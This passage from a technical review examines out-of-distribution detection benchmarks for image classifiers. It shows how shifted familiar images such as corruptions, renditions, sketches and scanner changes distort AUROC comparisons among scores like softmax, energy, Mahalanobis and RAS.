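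Yang and colleagues also tried a score based almost entirely on a picture's style. The first layer of an image network produces a set of filtered copies of the picture, called channels. They took the mean and standard deviation of each channel, fitted a probability model to these numbers on MNIST, and scored new pictures by how probable their numbers were. Averaging over the whole picture discards the position of every stroke, so the score contains very little information for distinguishing a 3 from an 8. On the first run it reached an AUROC of 99.79 for the letters and at least 99.9 for every other new-class set. A detector could therefore pass the old test almost perfectly without recognizing digits.

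In the second run, the style score fell to 70.27 on the near new classes and 72.58 on the far ones. That is a large drop, but 70 is still well above what softmax and energy managed on the same images. One likely reason is that postal digits, like MNIST digits, are light strokes on a dark background. Adding shifted images exposes a reliance on style only if their style is stranger than that of the new classes, so a tester should choose them with that in mind. (Yang and colleagues went on to use these statistics in a score of their own, SEM, which tries to discount appearance.)

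### How much depends on the mixture

DIGITS has 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 postal digits, so about 78% of its familiar images are shifted. Softmax had an AUROC of 88.77 for ordinary digits against letters and 32.54 for the whole mixture. The mixture's AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for ordinary and shifted digits, weighted by the number of images in each group. Assuming that both runs used the same network, the AUROC for shifted digits against letters was therefore about 16.6.

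Readers can use that figure to calculate the result for a different mixture. If half of the familiar images were shifted, softmax would score about 53, and if a tenth were, about 82. Only the mixture changes, not the detector or the pictures. A postal service that rarely scans unusual digits and a mapping company that reads house numbers all day would draw opposite conclusions about the same detector. Neither should rely on a mixture determined by the sizes of some public datasets. Reporting each shifted set separately lets readers apply their own weights.

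Yang and colleagues published the first run only for DIGITS, but OBJECTS can be roughly compared with the standard CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. That test uses the same network design and nearly the same near new classes. Softmax averaged 88.0 on it and energy 87.6, against 71.5 and 65.9 on OBJECTS. The drop is smaller than on DIGITS but still large. OBJECTS also treats five ImageNet categories as dogs, and one of them, the African hunting dog, is a separate species. A developer who wants the system to refuse wolves might well want it to refuse African hunting dogs too.

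The COVID benchmark comes closest to a real deployment, but its design has the most serious flaw. The classifier learns to tell positive from negative chest X-rays using images from one region. The shifted group contains 375 images, 132 from one other source and 243 from another, and all of them are positive. If a score ranked positive images below negative ones everywhere, the shifted group would score low even if the change of hospital had no effect. A classifier that called every image from the other sources positive would also look perfectly accurate on this group. The test includes no uninfected patients from other hospitals, so it cannot measure how often the rule would refuse them.

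In the baseline results on COVID, the AUROC against CT scans was 11.31 for softmax and 13.14 for energy, so both usually rated a CT scan as more familiar than a chest X-ray. Mahalanobis reached 81.21. Without a first run that excludes the other hospitals' images, nobody can tell how much of the softmax and energy failure those images caused.

### Tests on ImageNet

*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that these three benchmarks are small and missing from their official code repository. It instead uses the full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD v1.5, which have two versions, ImageNet-1K and its 200-class subset, ImageNet-200.

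Zhang and colleagues add three sets of shifted images to the familiar test images. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photos damaged in 15 ways at five levels of severity, from which they sample 10,000 images. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 of the familiar classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of ordinary photos. They use the same new-class images when testing with and without these sets.

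On ImageNet-1K, adding the shifted images lowered most detectors' AUROC by more than 10 points on new classes similar to the training classes. Softmax fell from 76.0 to 60.8. GradNorm, a gradient-based score, fell from 73.0 to 62.7, overtaking softmax. A developer choosing between the two on the standard test would therefore have picked softmax, which does worse when shifted images are included. MOS, a training method that sorts classes into groups and works at both the group and class levels, fell the least, from 72.9 to 66.2.

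Training on altered pictures helped, though not with every score. In the full-spectrum test, AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted versions of each training photo, raised softmax from 60.8 to 63.1. It raised SHE, a score that compares an input's features with stored patterns from the training data, from 61.2 to 69.7, the best result on near new classes in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On far new classes, SHE stayed at 83.0 to 83.1. PixMix, another way of altering training pictures, slightly lowered GradNorm's result on near new classes.

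Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training pictures lead a network to rely on features connected with the class instead of incidental ones. They offer this as a possible explanation for why augmentation also helped on the standard test, and the same reasoning would apply to the sketch. A network trained on pictures of dogs altered in many ways should be less likely to produce unusual features for a strange-looking dog.

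### Accepted images are not always read correctly

Judging whether to accept all these images requires knowing the classifier's accuracy, which the same tests provide. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet-1K test photos, but only 54.4% of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test, which include 45,000 ordinary photos and 50,000 shifted images. If the 54.4% figure pools all 95,000 images, accuracy on the shifted images alone was about 35%.

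A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would therefore accept all 50,000 shifted images and pass on wrong labels for about two thirds of them. Under the failure target, those would be more than 30,000 mistakes by the detector. Full-spectrum AUROC should always be reported with the accuracy on each shifted set. AugMix improved both AUROC and accuracy, which rose to 57.5% on the mixed familiar images, but a detector that only learned to accept shifted images would improve just the AUROC.

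Zhang and colleagues also tested two models with much broader training, CLIP and DINOv2. They used CLIP without any training on ImageNet labels. DINOv2 had learned its features from unlabelled pictures, and they added a linear classifier for ImageNet on top. They compared both with a supervised ImageNet classifier that used the same type of network. CLIP was substantially better than the supervised classifier at detecting far new classes, with or without the shifted images, but the results for near classes were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the supervised classifier at every detection task and at classification.

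These results are promising, but they don't show that a better familiarity score is responsible. Both models were trained on enormous image collections, so art, blur and odd viewpoints were probably less unusual for them than for a network trained only on ImageNet photos. Developers who can use such a model still gain a practical advantage, and using one may be easier than obtaining a new score.

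### Newer scores on the same test

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports full-spectrum results for more than 20 methods, including its own, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS). RAS changes an input's features before computing the energy score. The developer first sorts the feature values of each familiar image from smallest to largest and averages them position by position to get a reference profile. RAS then replaces each feature of a new input with the profile value of the same rank. If the profile is 1, 4, 9 and an input has features 0.5, 20 and 3, they become 1, 9 and 4, which removes the 20 that might have produced an overconfident answer.

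The next table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' standard results for ImageNet-1K and ResNet-50. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the same five new-class sets. The last column comes from the weighted-average formula, with 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images. The ASH method removes most of the smaller feature values and scales up the rest.

| Score | Ordinary only | Ordinary and shifted | Shifted only (calculated) |
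|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 81.5 | 67.7 | 55 |
| Energy | 84.0 | 66.7 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.5 | 66.3 | 52 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 | 56 |
| ASH | 89.7 | 76.3 | 64 |
| GradNorm | 83.3 | 75.2 | 68 |

The combined figures look mediocre but usable. Those in the last column are much worse, and show that energy and nearest neighbour could barely tell a shifted familiar image from a new class. RAS brings a modest improvement, and was not designed to ignore appearance. ASH and GradNorm do better here, but ASH's lead may not carry over to other networks. In the standard test with a vision transformer, the same version of ASH had an AUROC of 22.7, because it assumes that feature values are never negative, and in that network they can be.

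Most of the difference between energy's 17-point loss on ImageNet-1K and its 29-point loss on ImageNet-200 (from 87.5 to 59.0) comes from the mixture of images. All 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R belong to the 200 classes, so they make up most of the familiar side of the smaller test. Taking a fifth of each of the other sets gives about 9,000 ordinary images and 34,000 shifted ones. With those numbers, the formula again gives energy an AUROC of about 51 on the shifted images alone, so the larger loss doesn't mean that ImageNet-200 is much harder.

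Averages over new-class sets also hide large differences between the sets. On ImageNet-1K with shifted images included, nearest neighbour scored 90.3 against textures and 43.8 against SSB-hard, a set of new classes chosen to resemble the trained ones. Mahalanobis scored 86.3 and 39.2. Both methods were good at spotting pictures that contain no object but worse than guessing at spotting new classes that resemble trained ones, as the wolf does. At the 95% threshold, every method in the ImageNet-1K table accepted at least 84% of SSB-hard images.

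### Changing the appearance of both sides

Testers deliberately alter only the familiar inputs in all the tests so far, except for the corrupted CIFAR-100 images in OBJECTS. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, argue that this makes it hard to separate the effects of covariate shift and semantic shift. Their ImageNet-FS-X benchmark alters familiar and new inputs in the same way. They group ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 families and divide each family as evenly as possible into familiar and new classes. For example, the dalmatian is familiar and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is new. They then split ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 the same way, so drawings of both breeds serve as shifted inputs, with the dalmatian still counted as familiar and the Great Pyrenees as new.

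Suppose a detector responds only to style, and half of the familiar images are drawings. In a one-sided test, where all the new-class images are photos, the detector ranks familiar photos and new photos at random and puts every familiar drawing below every new photo, so its AUROC is the average of 50% and 0%, or 25%. In a two-sided test, where half of the new-class images are also drawings, it gains as much from ranking new drawings below familiar photos as it loses from ranking familiar drawings below new photos, so its AUROC is 50%. The one-sided test lowers a style detector's score more, but the two-sided test shows more directly whether a detector can recognize classes across styles. The two-sided test is the better choice if new classes in deployment will vary in appearance as much as familiar ones.

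Noda and colleagues tested nine methods based on CLIP. Adding the altered pictures lowered each method's AUROC by between 3.7 and 7.3 points, compared with the same class split on ordinary photos only. The best method, NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of things outside the label list, fell from 81.0 to 75.1. These drops are smaller than most in OpenOOD v1.5, but the two-sided design probably explains part of the difference, so they are weak evidence that CLIP is less sensitive to appearance.

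The ranking of the nine methods barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the simpler test could be enough for choosing among them. This doesn't hold in general, since GradNorm overtook softmax in OpenOOD v1.5. Noda and colleagues also conclude that methods trained on a few ImageNet photos per class lose more than methods without such training, but the evidence is thin. The trained methods lost 5.9 points on average and the others 5.3, and the largest single loss was for CLIPN-A, which had no such training.

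Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses natural changes in appearance. Half of it is wildlife photos, where the shifted images come from cameras in new locations. The other half is satellite images of buildings and land, where the shifted images come from different years. On the satellite images, all nine methods scored between 51 and 57, close to guessing. On the wildlife photos, NegLabel scored highest, at 78.7, while NegPrompt, which scored highest on ImageNet-FS-X, scored lowest, at 57.6.

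The basic problem behind these poor results was that CLIP could not tell the species and buildings apart, even in familiar settings. Without extra training, it labelled only 7.6% of wildlife photos correctly at familiar locations and 14.7% at new ones. For satellite images, the figures were 20.1% and 22.6%, so accuracy did not fall with the shift to new cameras and years. Training on a few examples raised wildlife accuracy to as much as 45%, but the methods that used it detected new species less well than the best methods without it. Wilds-FS-X has no separate first run, so the effect of the shift on detection remains unknown.

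### Scoring the shifted images separately

Zhang and colleagues merge ordinary and shifted images into one familiar group. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) argues against this for medical images. Hospitals often lack the varied data needed to make a classifier work on every scanner, so detecting the change may be more useful than hoping the classifier still works. *OpenMIBOOD* keeps the shifted images separate and measures how well each detector distinguishes them from ordinary ones. This suits the validated-conditions target, but the results are just as useful for the new-class target if read differently. An AUROC of 100 means the detector would flag every shifted image, and 50 means it treats shifted and ordinary images alike.

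OpenMIBOOD has three benchmarks. In MIDOG, a classifier looks for dividing cells in tumour tissue. The shifted images come from other scanners, and the near new classes are mostly other types of cancer. In PhaKIR, the classifier identifies instruments in gallbladder surgery, and the shift is smoke from burning tissue. In OASIS-3, the classifier separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people, and the shifts are a different scanner and a different type of MRI image. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 methods on all three benchmarks. The table shows four of the methods, with the AUROC for shifted images first and for near new classes second.

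| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 99.2 / 91.8 | 65.1 / 97.1 | 100.0 / 99.5 |
| ViM | 59.7 / 62.7 | 72.4 / 81.1 | 98.8 / 98.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 / 61.6 | 34.1 / 55.4 | 98.8 / 97.7 |
| Maximum softmax | 53.4 / 55.9 | 32.0 / 50.2 | 37.0 / 53.5 |

The Mahalanobis score computed over several layers performs clearly best on near new classes, averaging 96.1 across the three benchmarks. But on MIDOG it separates other scanners even better than other cancers, so a threshold that catches most of the new cancers would also refuse nearly every image from another scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues traced the cause by comparing two of the new-class groups. The detector almost perfectly separated the group with a different cell type, species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on the group that had a different cell type and came from the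 same scanner and institution as the training data.

This repeats the MNIST style score result in a medical setting. The method uses early layers of the network, which mainly represent edges and colours, and most of the new-class images in the benchmark also look different from the training images. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the near new classes for ImageNet-1K are natural photographs like the training images, the same method scored 49.7, which is no better than guessing. A developer who saw only the medical averages would have concluded that the method was good at detecting unfamiliar diseases, when it was actually good at detecting a change of scanner.

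Nearest neighbour and softmax scored below 50 on the surgical smoke, meaning they rated smoky pictures as more familiar than clear ones, so they would cause few extra refusals there. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that light smoke often covers parts of the picture without instruments, and representing those parts does little to help a network name instruments. They expect that smoke would matter more if the task were to identify organs. The result of a false-alarm test on one task may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same camera and smoke.

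The near column also needs checking before anyone uses it to measure missed new classes. OASIS-3 includes CT scans of the same patients whose MRI scans make up the familiar data, and the correct diagnoses for the CT scans are still on the label list. Gutbrod and colleagues nevertheless count the CT scans as near new classes because they expect a classifier trained on MRI to be unreliable on CT. Under the definitions used for the dog sketch, these scans are covariate-shifted familiar inputs, so a tester whose target is new classes would have to move them to that group and recompute the results.

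## Testing for missed new classes

In OpenMIBOOD, some of the new tumour types also came from a different scanner, so a detector could flag them because of the scanner alone. To rule this out, a test for missed new classes needs images collected in the same way as the training data, so that only the class differs. A developer who controls the training data can hold out some of its classes, as Noda and colleagues did with ImageNet. Otherwise, the test images should come from the same sources and labelling process as the training data.

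The tester also has to remove any "new" image that shows a trained class. Suppose one in ten does. At the usual threshold, a detector that refuses every truly new image still accepts about 95% of these mislabeled ones, so its measured FPR95 is about 9.5% instead of zero. A detector that accepts 30% of truly new images would have a measured FPR95 of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 95% = 36.5%. Mislabeled images therefore make a detector look worse than it is, while a difference in appearance usually makes it look better.

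Both flaws are common in tests built around ImageNet-1K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that an earlier set of new classes includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is a training class. Other popular sets cover a single domain, such as textures, or come from a different photo collection. Yang and colleagues built a replacement designed to avoid both flaws.

### How ImageNet-OOD removes ambiguous classes

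ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection whose categories are organized by WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Both were produced by the same procedure, so photos from categories found only in ImageNet-21K should look much like the training photos. Many of these categories overlap with trained classes, though, so Yang and colleagues removed four kinds of overlapping categories.

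| Problem | Example | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| One category contains another | "Frozen dessert" includes ice cream, a trained class | Everything above or below a trained class in WordNet |
| WordNet leaves out a connection | "Herbivore" includes cattle, but WordNet does not link them | Categories under "organism" |
| A trained label could be read more broadly | A dog-or-vehicle classifier could be an animal-or-vehicle classifier, so a cat may not be new | Categories that the trained classes would cover if defined as broadly as possible |
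| People cannot tell the pictures apart | Viola and violin, aqualung and scuba diver | Look-alike classes and individual images |

The last kind required people to look at pictures. After the first two steps, 5,074 candidate categories remained. Yang and colleagues compared each trained class only with its siblings, the categories directly under the same parent. For "microwave", these include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 13,831 pairs to check, compared with over five million if every candidate had been compared with all 1,000 trained classes.

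The shortcut works only if categories further apart in WordNet do not overlap, but some do. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart, yet nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues also inspected the 1,000 candidate images whose network features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K test photos. The manual selection took 20 hours and a final review took 6. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

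Most of those classes are tools, household objects, clothing, vehicles and food. The published list still includes a few people and plants, such as "nurse" and "okra", but no animals. ImageNet-OOD therefore contains nothing like the wolf, and someone building an animal classifier would need a different set of new classes.

### Three experiments on what the scores respond to

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores. Four use the network's outputs: maximum softmax, energy, Max-Logit (the largest logit) and Max-Cosine (the largest cosine similarity between an input's features and a class's weights). The other five use or alter its features: Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, ViM, ASH-B (a version of ASH) and ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values.

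Yang and colleagues also tested whether the kind of change matters when the amount of visual difference is about the same. They divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions of trained classes, into 100 groups each, so that the images within a group were all about equally far from their closest ImageNet-1K photo. They measured these distances with a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. For each score, computed on a ResNet-50 classifier, they measured how well it separated each group from ordinary ImageNet photos and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each dataset.

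At similar distances, the newer scores were better at separating ordinary photos from renditions of known classes than from new classes. For energy, the fitted lines started at an AUROC of about 86% for renditions and about 77% for new classes. The gap was statistically significant for energy, ViM and ReAct, but not for maximum softmax.

This result has two weaknesses. First, the starting point of each line describes images at distance zero, and the test contains few if any of those, although the lines for energy and ViM also stayed apart over the distances that Yang and colleagues plotted. Second, Averly and Chao found that ResNet-50 mislabels most renditions, so some of the low scores may reflect mistakes by the classifier.

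A zoomed-in ostrich photo from Yang and colleagues avoids the second problem, because the classifier labels it correctly both before and after the zoom. The original ImageNet photo scored higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on softmax and on three newer scores. After the zoom, the classifier still labeled it "ostrich" with 98% confidence. The table gives the share of new-class images that scored lower than the zoomed-in photo.

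| Score | New-class images ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

With a threshold that refuses 75% of new-class images, softmax and energy would accept the zoomed ostrich and the other two would refuse it. Only the framing changed, so this example isolates the effect of appearance better than the matched-distance experiment does, but it is a single photo chosen as an illustration.

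In the third experiment, Yang and colleagues used five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. No image is familiar to such a network, so a score should separate any two sets of images no better than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the scores stayed near chance, at about 50%. But heavily blurred photos scored as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photos and artistic renditions scored as more familiar. Two other convolutional designs gave similar results, except for the ViM score on one of them.

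The scores can therefore respond to blur and noise before a network has learned anything. But this doesn't explain the false alarms on renditions, because untrained networks made renditions look more familiar, while trained ones make them look less familiar. The experiment may be more useful for checking test sets. If an untrained network's scores separate the new-class images from the familiar ones, the two sets differ in basic image properties such as sharpness, and a detector could rely on that difference. ImageNet-OOD passes this check.

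### The main results

The main comparison averages results over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is the AUROC for separating familiar images from new-class images. The first column takes its new classes from OpenImage-O, which people also checked by hand but which comes from a different photo collection. The other four columns use new classes from ImageNet-OOD and differ only in their familiar images.

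| Score | Ordinary photos, OpenImage-O | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
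| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

When ImageNet-OOD is tested against ordinary photos, the best newer score beats maximum softmax by less than one point. Six of the nine scores fall between 79.5 and 80.7, so that column alone gives a tester little reason to prefer any of them.

The last two columns do give a reason, since every method scores below 50 on renditions and sketches. This means the methods usually rate photos of new classes as more familiar than redrawn versions of known ones. Nearest neighbour rates a sketch of a trained class as more familiar than a photo of a new class in only about one pair in four. Softmax also does badly, but it scores highest in both columns. ViM ties with softmax on ordinary photos but scores almost 15 points lower on sketches.

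Yang and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, which fixed the miss rate at 25%. They then counted false alarms in the strict sense, meaning familiar images that the classifier labelled correctly but the rule refused. Softmax refused 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photos, 42% of the renditions and 54% of the corrupted photos. Energy refused 19%, 61% and 67%, and nearest neighbour 58%, 83% and 92%. The classifier's mistakes therefore cannot explain all the low scores on shifted images.

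GradNorm scored higher than softmax when Zhang and colleagues added shifted images to the familiar set, but it does worse than softmax when the familiar images are ordinary. With a ResNet-50, it scored 73.8 on ImageNet-OOD, against 79.2 for softmax. A developer choosing between them needs to know how often shifted images will arrive.

Yang and colleagues attribute the newer scores' advantage on OpenImage-O to how its images look. ASH-B beats softmax by 5.5 points on that dataset and ViM beats softmax by 4.3, but both gains vanish on ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to give low scores to texture-like pictures and ASH-B to pictures containing text.

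The two sets may also differ in how close their classes are in meaning to the trained ones. ImageNet-OOD consists of siblings of trained classes, so its classes may be closer, which would make them harder to detect whatever they looked like. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. On ImageNet-1K, energy scored higher than a softmax score with rescaled logits on far new classes (89.5 versus 87.6) but lower on near ones (75.9 versus 77.1). Their far sets differ from ImageNet in both appearance and meaning, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations either.

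ReAct's low average also calls for caution, because Yang and colleagues took their settings from the original papers, and a cap that suits one network may not suit the other twelve. With a ResNet-50, ReAct scored 77.4 on Zhang and colleagues' near new classes, slightly above the rescaled softmax.

### Why Max-Logit finds more new classes but fewer failures

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit scores higher than softmax on new-class detection (80.5 to 79.8) but lower on failure detection (84.1 to 86.9). This is surprising because both tasks require refusing every new-class image and differ only in whether to refuse familiar photos that the classifier mislabels.

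Yang and colleagues therefore scored the correctly and wrongly classified photos separately.

| Score | Correct photos against new classes | Mislabelled photos against new classes | Correct photos against mislabelled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Max-Logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

The overall AUROC is again an average, weighted by the shares of photos the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly. ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76%, so softmax gets 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2, and Max-Logit gets 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4. Compared with softmax, Max-Logit loses about half a point of overall AUROC on correctly classified photos and gains 1.7 points on mislabelled ones. It ranks new-class images almost exactly where softmax does, so its whole advantage comes from rating the classifier's mistakes as more familiar.

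An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dog, cat and horse classifier gives a photo of a dog the logits 7.8, 8.0 and 2, and so labels it a cat. Because the top two logits are nearly equal, the maximum softmax probability is only 0.55, but the largest logit is 8.0. A photo of a chair gets the logits 5, 2 and 1, so its maximum softmax probability is 0.94 and its largest logit is 5. Max-Logit ranks the dog above the chair, which is right for someone who wants to refuse only new classes. Someone who wants to stop wrong answers needs to refuse both photos, and using Max-Logit instead of softmax makes the mislabelled dog more likely to be accepted.

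The gain for the new-class target is therefore real but small. Yang and colleagues judge it more harshly because they are concerned with safety, and a mislabelled photo that passes the filter gives the user a wrong answer.

### Testing the two shifts on separate axes

Wang and colleagues built another benchmark that separates changes in meaning from changes in appearance. They describe an image by its semantic attributes, such as the shape of a bird's beak, which determine its label, and its covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the label. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of semantic attributes, and a covariate shift is a change in the distribution of covariate attributes. This fits the wolf better than their definition in terms of p(y|x). For a car's vision system trained on cars in daylight, a bicycle is a semantic shift and nightfall is a covariate shift.

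Wang and colleagues test semantic shift with the Semantic Shift Benchmark. One part takes new classes from ImageNet-21K, and other parts split collections of birds, cars and aircraft into trained and new types. Each part has an easy and a hard group, and the hard bird species share more visual attributes with the trained species than the easy ones do. These splits resemble the wolf example more closely than ImageNet-OOD does. For covariate shift, Wang and colleagues use corrupted ImageNet photos, artistic renditions, and birds pasted onto other backgrounds.

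They count both kinds of shift as things to detect. For someone who wants to refuse only new classes, a high AUROC on covariate shift suggests false alarms. These are their ImageNet results with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

| Score | Corrupted photos | Renditions | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Max-Logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.1 |
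| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

The three scores are practically tied on new classes. Max-Logit and energy are much more sensitive to renditions than softmax, which agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results even though the new classes are different. Wang and colleagues recommend Max-Logit and energy partly because of their better overall averages, but almost all of their advantage over softmax in these tests comes from covariate shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats both shifts as targets, and reports that its new detector has the best average on each. If the target is new classes, only the semantic-shift result counts as an improvement.

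Wang and colleagues also propose outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an accepted image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, and a refused out-of-distribution image as a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. If a rule accepts six images, five of them correctly labelled, and refuses four shifted ones, three of which the classifier would have mislabelled, it scores 8/10. Averaged over thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.661 for softmax, 0.658 for Max-Logit and 0.655 for energy. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to prefer the newer scores.

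### Why training on outlier examples did not scale

Outlier Exposure trains a network on extra images from outside its classes, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the labels for those images. With CIFAR-10, it looked like a near-complete solution, raising the average AUROC of the softmax score from 93.4 to 98.6 in Wang and colleagues' tests on six other datasets.

It did much worse with larger images and more classes. The next table uses the Max-Logit score with two sources of outlier examples: Places, a collection of scene photographs, and YFCC15M, a large general collection. The last column averages the easy and hard groups for ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. These averages were recalculated from the individual results because two of the printed averages do not match them.

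| Training | Renditions | ImageNet new classes, easy / hard | New birds, easy / hard | All new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Outliers from Places | 80.5 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 81.0 |
| Outliers from YFCC15M | 82.0 | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 74.2 |

The failure varied across datasets. Scene photographs helped slightly with ImageNet's new classes and made renditions look more familiar, which counts as an improvement under the new-class target. The largest losses were on birds with the Places outliers and on aircraft with YFCC15M.

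Wang and colleagues argue that Outlier Exposure works when the extra images resemble the new classes in the test. For CIFAR-10 they used 300,000 random images as outliers, which usually included the nearest neighbours of the test's unfamiliar images. At the larger scale this was no longer consistently true, and detection got worse as the distance between the outliers and the test images grew. They also tried outliers from YFCC15M on the small datasets, but these did no better than the original 300,000 images. This suggests that detection was worse at the larger scale because of the choice of outliers, and not just the size of the problem.

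This agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment with an "anything else" class. Anyone testing this kind of detector should check how similar its outlier training examples are to the new classes in the test. If they are very similar, a good result shows only that the network can recognize more things like those it saw in training.

### Transformers and newer training

All 13 networks in the main ImageNet-OOD table are convolutional. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, are now common, and the ranking of scores may differ for them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. They trained both on four small image datasets, grouped the new-class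 datasets into near, middle and far by their distance in CLIP's feature space, and used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best.

Simple scores based on probabilities, such as maximum softmax, were best at catching the classifier's mistakes on familiar images for both kinds of network, including transformers.

The best scores for detecting new classes depended on the network and on how much the new classes differed from the training classes. On VGG-13, energy and Max-Logit most consistently ranked near the top for similar classes, while scores based on distances and decision boundaries did better on more distant ones. On transformers, no family of scores dominated for similar classes. For more distant classes, the top scores mostly measured how much of an input's features could not be reconstructed from a compressed description of the training features,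 which is similar to a quantity ViM uses. These tests compared new-class images only with correctly classified familiar images, so a score gained nothing from rating misclassified familiar images as familiar.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the difference to how tightly the features cluster. In VGG-13, the features of each class gathered closely around a mean that lined up with the classifier's weights for that class, while this alignment was much weaker in the transformers. The researchers also trained a model to predict from such measurements, without new-class images, which scores would do well on a new network. Trained on VGG-13, the model worked on another convolutional network, where its shortlists of scores reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55–80% compared with always using the strongest single score.

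It was less useful elsewhere. On 47 ImageNet classifiers of many designs, its shortlists averaged a shortfall of 1.05, against 4.64 for the best single score, but random shortlists of the same size averaged 1.25. On the fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did better than the predicted ones. For now, a developer has to test several scores on the actual network.

A version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales every feature vector to the same length performed best in 34% of the tests on the 47 classifiers, compared with 6% for the original. The original's low score of 64.8 on ImageNet-OOD may therefore be due more to using unscaled features than to measuring distance.

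Which detector works best depends on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no detector was best for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, energy beat softmax by about one point after ordinary training but trailed it by more than four after Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels.

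These results don't show whether a transformer would also rate sketches of known things below photos of new ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main tests include no shifted familiar images, and their new classes come from other photo collections. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compares networks trained only on ImageNet, including a Swin transformer, with models that had much broader training. The ImageNet networks were competitive at detecting fog and rain but clearly worse at detecting unknown objects on the road, and the gap was particularly large for the transformer. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance, although the driving study fits statistical models to the features instead of using the standard scores.

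The evidence on misses is more direct for newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, which matches the collection process about as closely as possible. It tests 21 detectors on networks ranging from ResNet-50 to large recent transformers, and every combination has an FPR95 of at least 64.4%. The transformer EVA02-L, which did best on other datasets, accepted an average of 21.2% of new-class images on those and 65.0% on this one. The Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network, and methods that reshape features or weights, such as ASH, were the weakest group.

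## Building a detector that discounts appearance

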